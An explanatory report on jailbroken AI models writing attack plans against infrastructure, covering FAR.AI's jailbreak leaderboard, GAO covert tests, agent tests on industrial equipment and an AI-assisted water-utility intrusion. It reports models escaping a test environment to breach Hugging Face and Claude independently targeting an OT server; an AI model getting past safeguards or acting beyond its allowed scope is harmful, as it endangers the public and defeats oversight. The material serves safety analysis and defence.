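# Cyberattack plans against infrastructure from jailbroken AI models, and why dual-use cyber capability is hard to withhold

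## Background: a jailbroken model plans an attack on an imaginary dam

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, can write code, find flaws in it and explain how the parts of a network connect. People who defend computer systems rely on those abilities, and attackers can use them just as well. AI developers therefore try to stop their models from helping with serious cyberattacks, above all those on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and hospitals whose failure endangers public safety or the economy.

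In July 2026, WIRED journalist Will Knight reported on a demonstration in which those measures failed. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, had built a tool that automatically searches for ways past a model's protections. With their protections defeated, some models wrote a detailed plan for a cyberattack on an imaginary hydroelectric dam. Knight did not include the text of the plan or report whether it would have worked.

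That makes it hard to know how worried to be. An attack plan lists, in order, the steps an attacker would take to get from a starting position to a stated effect on a target. A fluent model can write such a list whether or not the steps are correct.

The US government did check the steps in a test from the same year. In the spring of 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four services produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two described a car bomb meant to kill many people, and two described attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The answers named targets, locations, timing and methods, and staff extracted each plan in less than 12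 hours. They then concluded that the plans were viable, based on their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO said the models pulled it together in hours, where a person would have needed weeks or months.

None of those four plans involved hacking, so they don't show whether the dam plan was sound. But they make it harder to assume that whatever a model writes under these conditions is plausible nonsense.

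### Chat models and agents

The dam plan came from a chat model, which takes in text and returns text, so a person would have had to carry out every step. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It runs a program, reads the output, decides what to run next, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent can therefore do some of the work that a chat model only describes.

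In the same month, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced the cyber safeguards on the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and the public versions have stronger protections against this sort of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that held up best when FAR.AI tested the public versions, but that result reflects its safeguards and is little indication of what the model could do without them.

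### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer trains the model beforehand to refuse certain requests and to rank the developer's standing instructions above a user's. When a request arrives, an input filter can block it. While the model works, monitors can check its intermediate reasoning or the activity inside its network for signs of a dangerous answer. An output filter checks the text before the user sees it. The company can also watch an account over time and close it. GAO's testers ran into safeguards including outright refusals, the removal of information and suspended accounts, and got past them with common techniques.

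The training is the only safeguard built into the model itself. The others work only if the developer runs the model on its own servers, as the developers of all the models in FAR.AI's test do.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreaks have been a problem for as long as chatbots have had safeguards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) said in December that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. That same month, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried. The researcher also described real progress, which they credited to developers' effort and investment. There was no sign yet that models were becoming robust just by getting smarter.

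Individual jailbreaks are often short-lived. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix one once they hear about it, and complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. (Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is a complaint from someone with jailbreaks to report.)

FAR.AI's staff broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks and wrote software that recombines them into new ones, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive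 weapons, and cyberattacks. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as reusable jailbreaks that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

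In the expert column, more than three quarters of the combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, though the one person who assembled them had not tuned them to any particular model. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed between models by more than a hundredfold.

Timm and colleagues set out to test cheap and accessible attacks, and the two models withstood them. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. The two models' zeros therefore don't conflict with the UK institute's unbroken record.

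The definition of success matters more for the dam. An automated grader scored each answer on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. FAR.AI staff who were not subject specialists labelled 600 answers to check the grader. Their standard for technical requests was that an answer be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but no expert did so. The grader agreed with the staff on 89% of answers. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks (11.4% in the cyber area) and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks. The table's counts of detailed and relevant answers are therefore more likely too low than too high, but they don't show how many of those answers were correct.

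The test also wasn't specific to infrastructure. Its cyber requests fell into six categories, including malware, network intrusion and denial of service, and none was specific to industrial equipment. It used only chat, with no agents. A high score would suggest that a dam plan was easier to obtain, but it wouldn't measure whether the plan was good.

Earlier research found that jailbreaking a model made its answers worse, an effect the researchers called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and they advise against counting on it.

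In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the scale as measuring how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how wide a range of requests it works on, and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's numbers bear on the last two, but they don't measure the gain in capability, which we would need to know to judge how useful the dam plan was.

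### The computers that run a dam

An organisation that operates a dam has two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, payroll and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. An IT failure loses the organisation data, money or working time, but an OT failure can send water or electric current where it shouldn't go. Plant engineers therefore put safe, continuous operation ahead of almost everything else. They keep equipment in service for decades and are slow to install software updates that require stopping a turbine.

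The basic device on the OT side is the controller, a small rugged computer wired to sensors and machinery. At a dam, it might read the water level and the position of a gate, compare them with what its program calls for, and run the motor that raises or lowers the gate. It repeats this cycle continuously on its own. In a waterworks, controllers start pumps, set valves and measure out treatment chemicals. Staff mostly monitor the equipment from an operator's screen, which displays the controllers' readings, raises alarms and lets a person send commands, such as a new gate position. For much of a shift, the screen is the operator's only view of the plant.

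Engineers once kept operational technology (OT) largely separate from other networks. Many plants have since linked the two so that managers can get live data and technicians can work remotely. GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the systems that carry electricity the last stretch to consumers were increasingly at risk from cyberattack, partly because of changes in their industrial control systems. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* warns utilities not to assume that an attacker needs direct access to control equipment to cause serious disruption. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it has an interest in raising alarm.

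An attack on such a dam has four broad stages. The attacker first learns about the target (reconnaissance), then gains access to a computer, often on the office side. Next, the attacker moves through the network towards the systems that matter, which at a dam usually means crossing from IT to OT. Finally, the attacker causes the intended effect, such as stopping a turbine or moving a gate to the wrong position.

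A written plan can run through all four stages in a page, but on a live network people try to interrupt the attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends teams to attack infrastructure organisations with their permission. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes one organisation whose security staff isolated all three of the computers that the team first compromised, each within 20 minutes, which forced the team to abandon its original route. The exercise then resumed on the assumption that an intruder was already inside, and the team found ways to privileged systems through the organisation's cloud services and its management of user accounts. A plan written without knowledge of that organisation could hardly have predicted either result.

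### Three questions about the plan

Nobody can flood a valley with the plan in Knight's story, because the dam does not exist. Whether the plan is still harmful depends on how much of it would work against a real dam, and on whether a developer should judge a model by that one answer or by how readily it would give such answers to anyone who gets past the safeguards.

Researchers use the term uplift for how much a model increases a person's chance, speed or scale of success compared with the best tools available without it. GAO's finding about hours instead of weeks concerns speed, but scale may matter more for water systems. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety newsletter, argues that AI lets attackers run vast numbers of attacks in parallel, which makes wastewater plants far more worthwhile targets than before. An attacker working at that scale wouldn't need an especially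 good plan for any one plant. The US government has started a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, to find and address cyber vulnerabilities at facilities in Texas, and officials intend to extend it nationally if it succeeds.

The third question is whether a developer could withhold such a plan without also denying help to the people who protect real dams. An engineer who wants to know how an intruder could get from the office network to the gate controllers will ask a model much the same question as the intruder would. If the model refuses, the engineer may well go elsewhere. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, warns that artificial limits on American models could send defenders to Chinese and other models.

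## Why a plan against a hypothetical target can count as a harm

Someone who calls the dam plan harmful could mean that the text is a harm in itself, because its existence makes the world worse no matter who reads it. They could also mean that it is a hazard, which makes some later harm more likely, or that it is evidence of a failed safeguard. Each claim needs different support, and one can be true of a plan without the others.

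Some content really is a harm in itself. A threat frightens the person who receives it, and a clinic that leaks a patient's records has wronged the patient even if no reader does anything with them. In its 2025 spotlight on misuse, GAO used "harmful content" as a broad label that takes in advice on crimes such as cyberattacks along with deepfakes. That's a handy category for deciding what to filter, but it does little to show that the dam plan was a harm in itself. The dam has no operator, nobody lives below it, and Knight and FAR.AI's researchers had no wish to attack one. If the plan does harm, it does so through what somebody might later do with it. (A plan that names a real substation comes closer, because a utility that hears of it may have to pay for guards or new equipment even if no attack follows.)

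The claim that a model's output is dangerous and the claim that a safeguard failed can each be true without the other. If a jailbroken model writes a plan that is wrong from start to finish, a safeguard has failed, but perhaps nobody is in danger. A model may also help an attacker by answering a question that its developer never meant to block, even though no safeguard has failed.

### GAO's covert tests

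The GAO tests of spring 2026 are good evidence that safeguards failed, but weaker evidence about hazard. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), staff consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid to cause economic harm. They selected the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO tested each platform once and identified them only as A to D, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies or to tell how a platform would have handled the scenario it wasn't assigned.

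*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. GAO's investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They set each test to end once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then succeeded with other common techniques that GAO did not publish. They started with free accounts and bought subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok when they needed to send more prompts. They therefore needed at most a consumer subscription and less than 12 hours, though GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

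The platforms set every plan in a major US city. One bomb plan named a hotel and the other a convention centre, and both gave an exact date and time. The firearms plan suggested a season, and the drone plan gave no timing. Both grid plans named specific substations and described physical attacks, not cyberattacks.

GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most tests of chatbots do. According to Brinsa, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. They found and photographed materials that the platforms had recommended, checked whether anyone would have to report such a purchase, and visited places named in the plans. They did not make a bomb or carry out any part of an attack. GAO acknowledged that safety concerns and lack of time kept them from verifying every step. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits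 of IT and cybersecurity, said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the experts had concluded the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an impact.

Brinsa reports that GAO used "viable" to mean that someone with the information could probably carry out a plan based on it. The term describes whether someone could attempt the attack. Its success would also depend on things outside the plan, such as traffic, weather and the police.

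### Did the safeguards fail?

All four companies replied to GAO. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, summarises the replies as largely saying that the companies continue to refine their platforms. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Only repeating the tests would show whether the improvements were enough.

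Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. It also disputed the comparison between models, FedScoop reports. Layering is a good answer to someone who has got past a single refusal, but a weaker one to GAO, whose investigators got the information they wanted from every platform, however many layers it had.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Walsh told FedScoop that, in what may be the same review, representatives of one company had sorted the results of more than 300 prompts into a third benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Walsh thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards", given that GAO's staff still got what they were after.

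Much of this disagreement is about whether to grade single responses or whole conversations. A company that grades one response at a time can find nearly all of them harmless even when the user gets a plan, because the useful pieces may be in a few responses or spread across many innocuous ones. An attacker needs only one successful conversation, so grading whole conversations is the better way to judge whether a safeguard keeps a plan from a determined user. Grading single responses is still useful for measuring how often safeguards get in the way of ordinary users.

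The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, contrasts GAO's written report, which describes safeguards that triggered before investigators circumvented them, with Walsh's public statement that the safeguards failed. Both descriptions are accurate, because the platforms detected a problem but did not stop the user from getting the information. After the testing ended, one company suspended the covert account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. Brinsa reports that GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account may keep the user from getting more plans, but it does not undo their access to the plans they have already read.

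One test per platform can refute a claim that the platform never gives out such information, but it is too little to estimate how often the platform does. FAR.AI's leaderboard, with its 1,500 combinations, comes much closer to measuring that rate.

A model's plan to attack an imaginary dam is still a safeguard failure if the developer intended the model to refuse to plan attacks on dams. Testers also have good reason to prefer invented targets. GAO's investigators got results about real hotels and substations, and the agency then had to redact the results to prevent misuse.

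### Information hazards

The standard definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition concerns risk, information in an attack plan can be hazardous before anyone has used it, even if the plan's target is fictional.

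Bostrom sorts these hazards into types, three of which apply to attack plans. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something people in some sense already know, which shortens an adversary's search through many options. The idea that hackers might open a dam's gates is too familiar to add much risk, but a plan for doing it could still contain hazardous data about the controllers or direct attention to the one route out of fifty worth trying.

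The definition includes the word "true", so it leaves out a plan that is wrong. Bostrom catalogued risks without arguing that people should suppress everything that carries one.

An information hazard justifies a refusal only if four conditions hold. The content must transfer from the fictional target to real ones. It must give some readers something they could not easily get otherwise. Some of those readers must act on it. And the expected damage must outweigh the value that people lose when the model refuses.

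| Request | Does the content transfer to a real target? | Does it add to what readers could easily get? | Would some readers act on it? | Do the benefits of refusing outweigh the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utility's training exercise | Yes, to that utility | Often | Unlikely unless it leaks | No |
| A thriller | Loosely | Rarely | Unlikely | No |
| A generic textbook outline | Yes, to almost any target | No | Perhaps, but it barely helps them | No |
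| A plan naming a real substation | It is already about one | Often | A few might | Usually |
| A confident plan that is wrong | No | No, though readers may think so | A few might try | Yes, since little is lost |

### Transfer from an imaginary dam to a real one

A plan to attack an imaginary dam can describe real equipment. Manufacturers sell the same controller to many plants, so a correct passage about misusing one model would apply wherever that model is used. Details specific to one plant, such as its network layout, account names and staff habits, would not apply elsewhere.

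One way to judge a plan against an invented dam is to see how much would have to change if a real dam were the target. If the user based the imaginary dam closely on a real one, almost nothing would change, and the plan is in effect a plan against the real dam. If the AI model made up the details, little beyond the general order of steps would still apply. Outsiders can't tell which of these the dam plan resembles without its text. GAO's plans don't need this test because the platforms suggested real places.

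The textbook outline transfers better than anything else in the table. It applies to almost any plant because it contains nothing specific to one, but for the same reason an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. Plans that transfer more widely tend to be less novel. A plan for one plant's peculiar network could be very useful to an attacker there and useless elsewhere. The worrying material is specific, correct information about equipment that many plants share.

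A thriller rarely needs working technical details, because invented equipment or a command that wouldn't work can make a scene just as believable. If a chapter contains correct settings that no reader of fiction would miss if they were left out, a developer should judge it as an attack plan, even though it is written as a story.

All of this assumes that a person applies the plan to a real target. That assumption is less reliable for agents, some of which have acted on real systems during simulated tasks.

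### The objection that the material is public

Withholding a plan seems pointless if an attacker could find everything in it with a search engine. The clearest example is the textbook outline, which students can read in any introductory course, so a model that refuses to repeat it protects nobody.

The objection also has some force against GAO, since its testers obtained nothing new. The agency stressed the time saved, and Bostrom's attention hazard explains how that could matter even though every fact was already available. Public information about substations is scattered among maps, equipment catalogues and news stories, and mixed with a great deal that is irrelevant or out of date. Somebody has to pick out the useful parts, which a model can do.

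But GAO's comparison of hours with weeks or months is a judgement. All four of its tests used chatbots, so the tests can't show how long the same staff would have needed with a search engine. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't, which is how they measure uplift.

The strength of the objection also depends on who reads the plan. An experienced intruder into industrial networks probably knows most of what a chatbot would put in a general plan. A novice knows less and has more to gain, but is also least able to notice a mistake. GAO's staff could ask a bomb squad commander whether a device would detonate, but a novice attacker has no such person to ask and may have to either trust the model or test the plan on a real system.

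A confident but wrong plan is therefore hard to classify. Because it adds no true information, it isn't an information hazard by Bostrom's definition. It may protect the target by wasting the attacker's time or getting the attacker caught. But it could also cause unplanned damage if someone sends wrong commands to live equipment. It could hurt the defenders too. An engineer who rehearses against a false account of how intruders would reach the gate controllers may leave the real route open. A test that scores answers on detail and relevance would count this plan as a successful jailbreak. That result would be correct evidence that the safeguard failed, but very little evidence of how dangerous the plan is.

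### The objection that nobody carried out the plan

The plan from FAR.AI's demonstration described a hypothetical dam, and nobody used the plan to attack a real one. These facts don't show that the plan was not hazardous, because most of the things we sensibly keep from strangers haven't been misused yet either.

A better version of the objection is that the copy of the plan Knight saw was held by people who would never use it, so it added almost nothing to the chance of an attack. I think this is right, and it means that the hazard is the model rather than the document.

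Whether a plan against a hypothetical target counts as a harm depends on how readily the model would write a similar plan for other people, how many people could get past its safeguards, and what some of them would do next.

There is evidence that some people would act on a harmful plan. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reports, and Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles using its model. The attempt in Yemen failed, and people who are willing to attack are not always able to. None of these people was attacking infrastructure through a computer, which requires different skills and probably attracts different people.

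Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO study, went further in a statement that Mascaro quotes, saying that unless Congress acts, it is a matter of when, not if, somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO's tests don't establish that, because they showed that a patient user could get a plan but didn't measure how many such users want to carry one out. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, are more careful. They note that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern, and they offer nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. In October 2026 they were still describing the first such attack as a future event, so any number put on its likelihood is an extrapolation.

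The intended readers of a utility's training exercise want to prevent the attack, so the remaining risk is that the document leaks. Utilities already hold network diagrams and inspection reports that would be at least as useful to an intruder, and they can protect the exercise the same way.

### Weighing the damage against the cost of refusing

The benefit of refusing one request is roughly the share of askers who would attempt an attack, multiplied by how much the answer raises their chance of success and by the damage a successful attack would do. The downside of refusing is what the average legitimate asker loses.

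Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people a year ask for something of this kind, ten of them intend an attack, the answer raises each attacker's chance of success by one in a thousand, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $10 million a year, or $10 per request, so refusing everyone is worthwhile only if the average legitimate asker loses less than $10. If the answer raises the chance of success by only one in 100,000, the expected damage drops to ten cents per request, and almost any legitimate use outweighs it. In either case, if half of the attackers would get the same answer from another model, refusing prevents only half as much damage.

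The result depends heavily on how much the answer helps, which is also what tests of safeguards measure worst. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has made the related objection that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He is right, and a count of jailbreaks is therefore not a measure of danger. Under FAR.AI's threshold, for example, a jailbreak counts as universal if it draws out mild answers to 54 of the 72 requests in an area, but not if it draws out only the single most dangerous answer. Shah's point doesn't show that the dam plan was among the mild answers, though. Somebody who knows about dams would have to read the plan to determine that.

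The weighing also explains why the same text can deserve different treatment depending on who asks for it. An attack plan that names a real substation is very useful to the company that runs the substation, but of little use to most other people who might lawfully ask. If the developer knows the request comes from that company, the requester is very unlikely to be an attacker and the answer is more useful. If the developer doesn't know who is asking, refusing is usually the better choice.

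### How the law and developers' policies treat instructions

Legislators faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, and the United States and Britain resolved it differently.

The American statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A page that is legal in a chemistry textbook can therefore be criminal to send to someone the sender knows is planning a bombing. The statute covers the vehicle bombs in GAO's tests but not instructions for hacking a dam. For those, prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those on conspiracy or aiding a crime.

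Intent can matter in civil cases too. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals, which most publishers, and presumably most AI developers, would not do.

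Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and since 2019 also to view it online. The offence depends mainly on what the information is, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had any terrorist purpose. It is a defence to have a reasonable excuse, which can include journalism or academic research. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, so ordinary information does not qualify merely because a terrorist could use it.

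The Act's definition of terrorism includes seriously disrupting an electronic system to influence a government or intimidate the public in support of a cause. A detailed plan for a cyberattack on a dam could therefore fall under section 58, and the dam being imaginary would be no defence if the contents were useful against real ones. A utility's engineer would have a reasonable excuse. The textbook outline and most thrillers would not be the kind of information the section covers, and a plan that was wrong throughout might not be "useful" to anybody. British law thus comes close to the premises about transfer and usefulness, while the American statute depends mostly on whether someone intends to act.

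Developers' usage policies are contracts with users and mostly follow the American approach of forbidding purposes. Under the Anthropic policy that took effect in September 2025, users may not develop or facilitate the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water treatment. It allows authorised penetration testing, in which a system's owner hires people to attack it. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 had a more general ban on destroying, compromising or breaching another person's system or property. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

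In theory, those rules separate the five requests quite well. But they are harder for a model to apply than for a judge, who can examine a defendant's messages, purchases and associates, because a model usually has only the conversation. Walsh told FedScoop that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. A user who claims to be testing a substation with the owner's permission may be telling the truth, but the model can't check that from the text alone.

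## What lies between a written plan and damage to a real plant

A plan to attack a dam is usable only if it meets four conditions. It must be correct, with true facts and steps that work as described. It must be specific to the target, because a step that works on one company's controller may do nothing on another's. Its reader must have the skill, money, time and access to carry it out. And the steps must cause the physical effect the attacker wants.

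A plan can be correct, specific and executable and still cause no damage. Suppose it describes how to open a gate at a particular dam. A reader who has never worked with industrial equipment might give up at the first error message. A more skilled reader might open the gate, but an operator might notice the falling water level and send a colleague to close it by hand before anyone downstream is flooded.

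A written plan may be enough for a control engineer but useless to a teenager, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it can be carried out. When an AI agent does the work, the agent's skill matters more than that of the person who started it.

FAR.AI's scores settle none of the four tests, and GAO's checks bear mainly on the first two.

### Frenos' test of written plans

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, has tested many more plans for attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers gave ten AI models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

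Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American model in 5.2%.

Luck can't explain gaps that large, since 2,520 attempts come to about 250 per model. Surprisingly, some frontier models did worse than a model anyone can download, possibly because they refused more often. If Frenos counted refusals as failures, a model with good safeguards could score low even if it was able to write the plan. Outsiders can't check this because Frenos did not name the models.

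The scoring matters even more, because Sabin doesn't say who or what judged the plans, or by what standard. A plan counted as a success if it led from the supplied information to the objective. A grader could check that every step follows from the one before, which would show that the plan is coherent. A grader could instead compare the plan with routes that experts already know to be open, which would be decent evidence that it is correct. Or somebody could run the plan on equipment. The 90% success rate would mean something different in each case, and until Frenos' standard is clear, it is safest to read it as a score for planning on paper.

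Frenos also stands to gain commercially from a finding that AI can plan attacks on OT. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes its product as a platform for simulated penetration testing of OT. That interest is a reason to want the models' names and the scoring rules, though not to dismiss the result.

Some parts of the set-up lowered the models' results and others raised them. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Axios that the researchers had guided the models with fairly simple software, and that a better version would have helped the models more. That is plausible, because a model that gets feedback can correct its mistakes. But the researchers also gave the models information that a real attacker would have to collect, so the question already contained much of what makes a plan specific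 to a plant.

Tailoring an attack to a particular plant used to be slow even for defenders, who rebuild attacks to practise against them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has an AI system called ALOHA that adapts attacks to particular hardware and software, advises on protection and then attacks again. PNNL (2026) says that in a simulated test at a water treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA, whereas most systems would have needed weeks to reconstruct the attack. PNNL is describing its own product, and its researchers knew the plant's equipment. But if the figure is even roughly right, tailoring an attack is becoming much faster for anyone who already has the details of the plant.

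### AI models with access to real equipment

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, tested AI agents in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective across eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They got from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

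In *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, Daws (2026) seems to include moving the equipment in the 16 minutes. Townsend's version is narrower and probably safer to rely on. The attack would be fast in either version, and even a 20-minute response, like that of the security staff in the CISA exercise, might have been too slow.

This is far better evidence of execution than any score for a written plan. The laboratory had machinery that could move, unlike the seven-step "Cooling Tower" simulation in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

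The test still leaves some big gaps. The agents started from a compromise at the perimeter, so the 16 minutes don't include the work of getting that far. Because the agents succeeded in every scenario, the test also doesn't show how much harder a plant would have to be before they failed. Even if the eight scenarios were a fair sample of real plants, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Moving a piece of equipment also doesn't necessarily break it. A working plant has alarms, operators and often mechanical protection that no command can override, because valves and motors sometimes malfunction even without an attack. Booz Allen, like Frenos, sells cybersecurity, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

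A test by the security company Forescout in September 2026 went much less smoothly. Its researchers had earlier found a flaw in the software of some industrial controllers and written an exploit (a working program that uses the flaw) for one of them. To test whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt the exploit to a similar controller from the same manufacturer, they gave Claude the exploit, a copy of the second controller's internal software, and the controller itself to practise on.

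Claude succeeded with a great deal of help. In one session, it misread the controller's software and produced an exploit that didn't work. In several others, it ran out of working memory before finding the cause of the failures. The researchers switched to a stronger version of Claude, steered it away from dead ends and supplied analysis when it got stuck. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees.

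After solving the main problem, Claude took 12 minutes to go from a test that did nothing to two working demonstrations, each of which made the controller send a harmless message. The researchers then asked it to build a program for controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and disabled the device for good.

Forescout, a security company, concedes that the same researcher could probably have adapted the exploit faster and for less money without AI, and still had a working controller at the end. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are older than the Claude Fable 5 that FAR.AI tested, so the result is a poor guide to how much help the best current models would need. Forescout expects the cost and the expertise required to fall.

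The difference between sixteen minutes and several days reflects the difference between the tasks. Forescout's task was to run the attacker's own code inside a controller, without the original source code or the usual debugging tools. Attackers rarely need to do that. As Forescout points out, several well-known attacks on industrial systems used the same ordinary commands that engineers use, which many controllers accept from anyone who can reach them. An intruder who is already inside the control network may not need an exploit. The Forescout result is reassuring about one difficult route, but much less so for a plant that has an easier one open.

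The dead controller shows that a failed attack can still do damage. An attacker who wanted to move a gate to a chosen position would have failed, and staff would have noticed the problem at once. But the utility would still have to replace the controller, and the equipment it ran might be out of action in the meantime. Sabin similarly says that industrial systems in general can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that an unsuccessful attack disrupts them. Utilities that let their own agents near live equipment run the same risk. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action a more immediate danger than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller.

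### The intrusion at Monterrey

In January 2026 an intruder using AI models broke into the office network of a utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Its other victims included 11 government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the utility.

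Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and improve the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and turn it into structured Spanish text. Dragos reviewed more than 350 items, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Another tool, for controlling compromised computers, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

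The intruder seems to have had no interest in the water system at first. They asked Claude to survey the office network, and it found a server that linked that network to the industrial systems. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, but it identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and researched ways through it. It then ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the industrial systems.

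Accounts differ on who took the initiative. Dragos stresses that Claude identified and assessed the server independently. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says the intruder instructed the model to attack it. Both can be true if the model pointed out the target and a person then decided to attack it.

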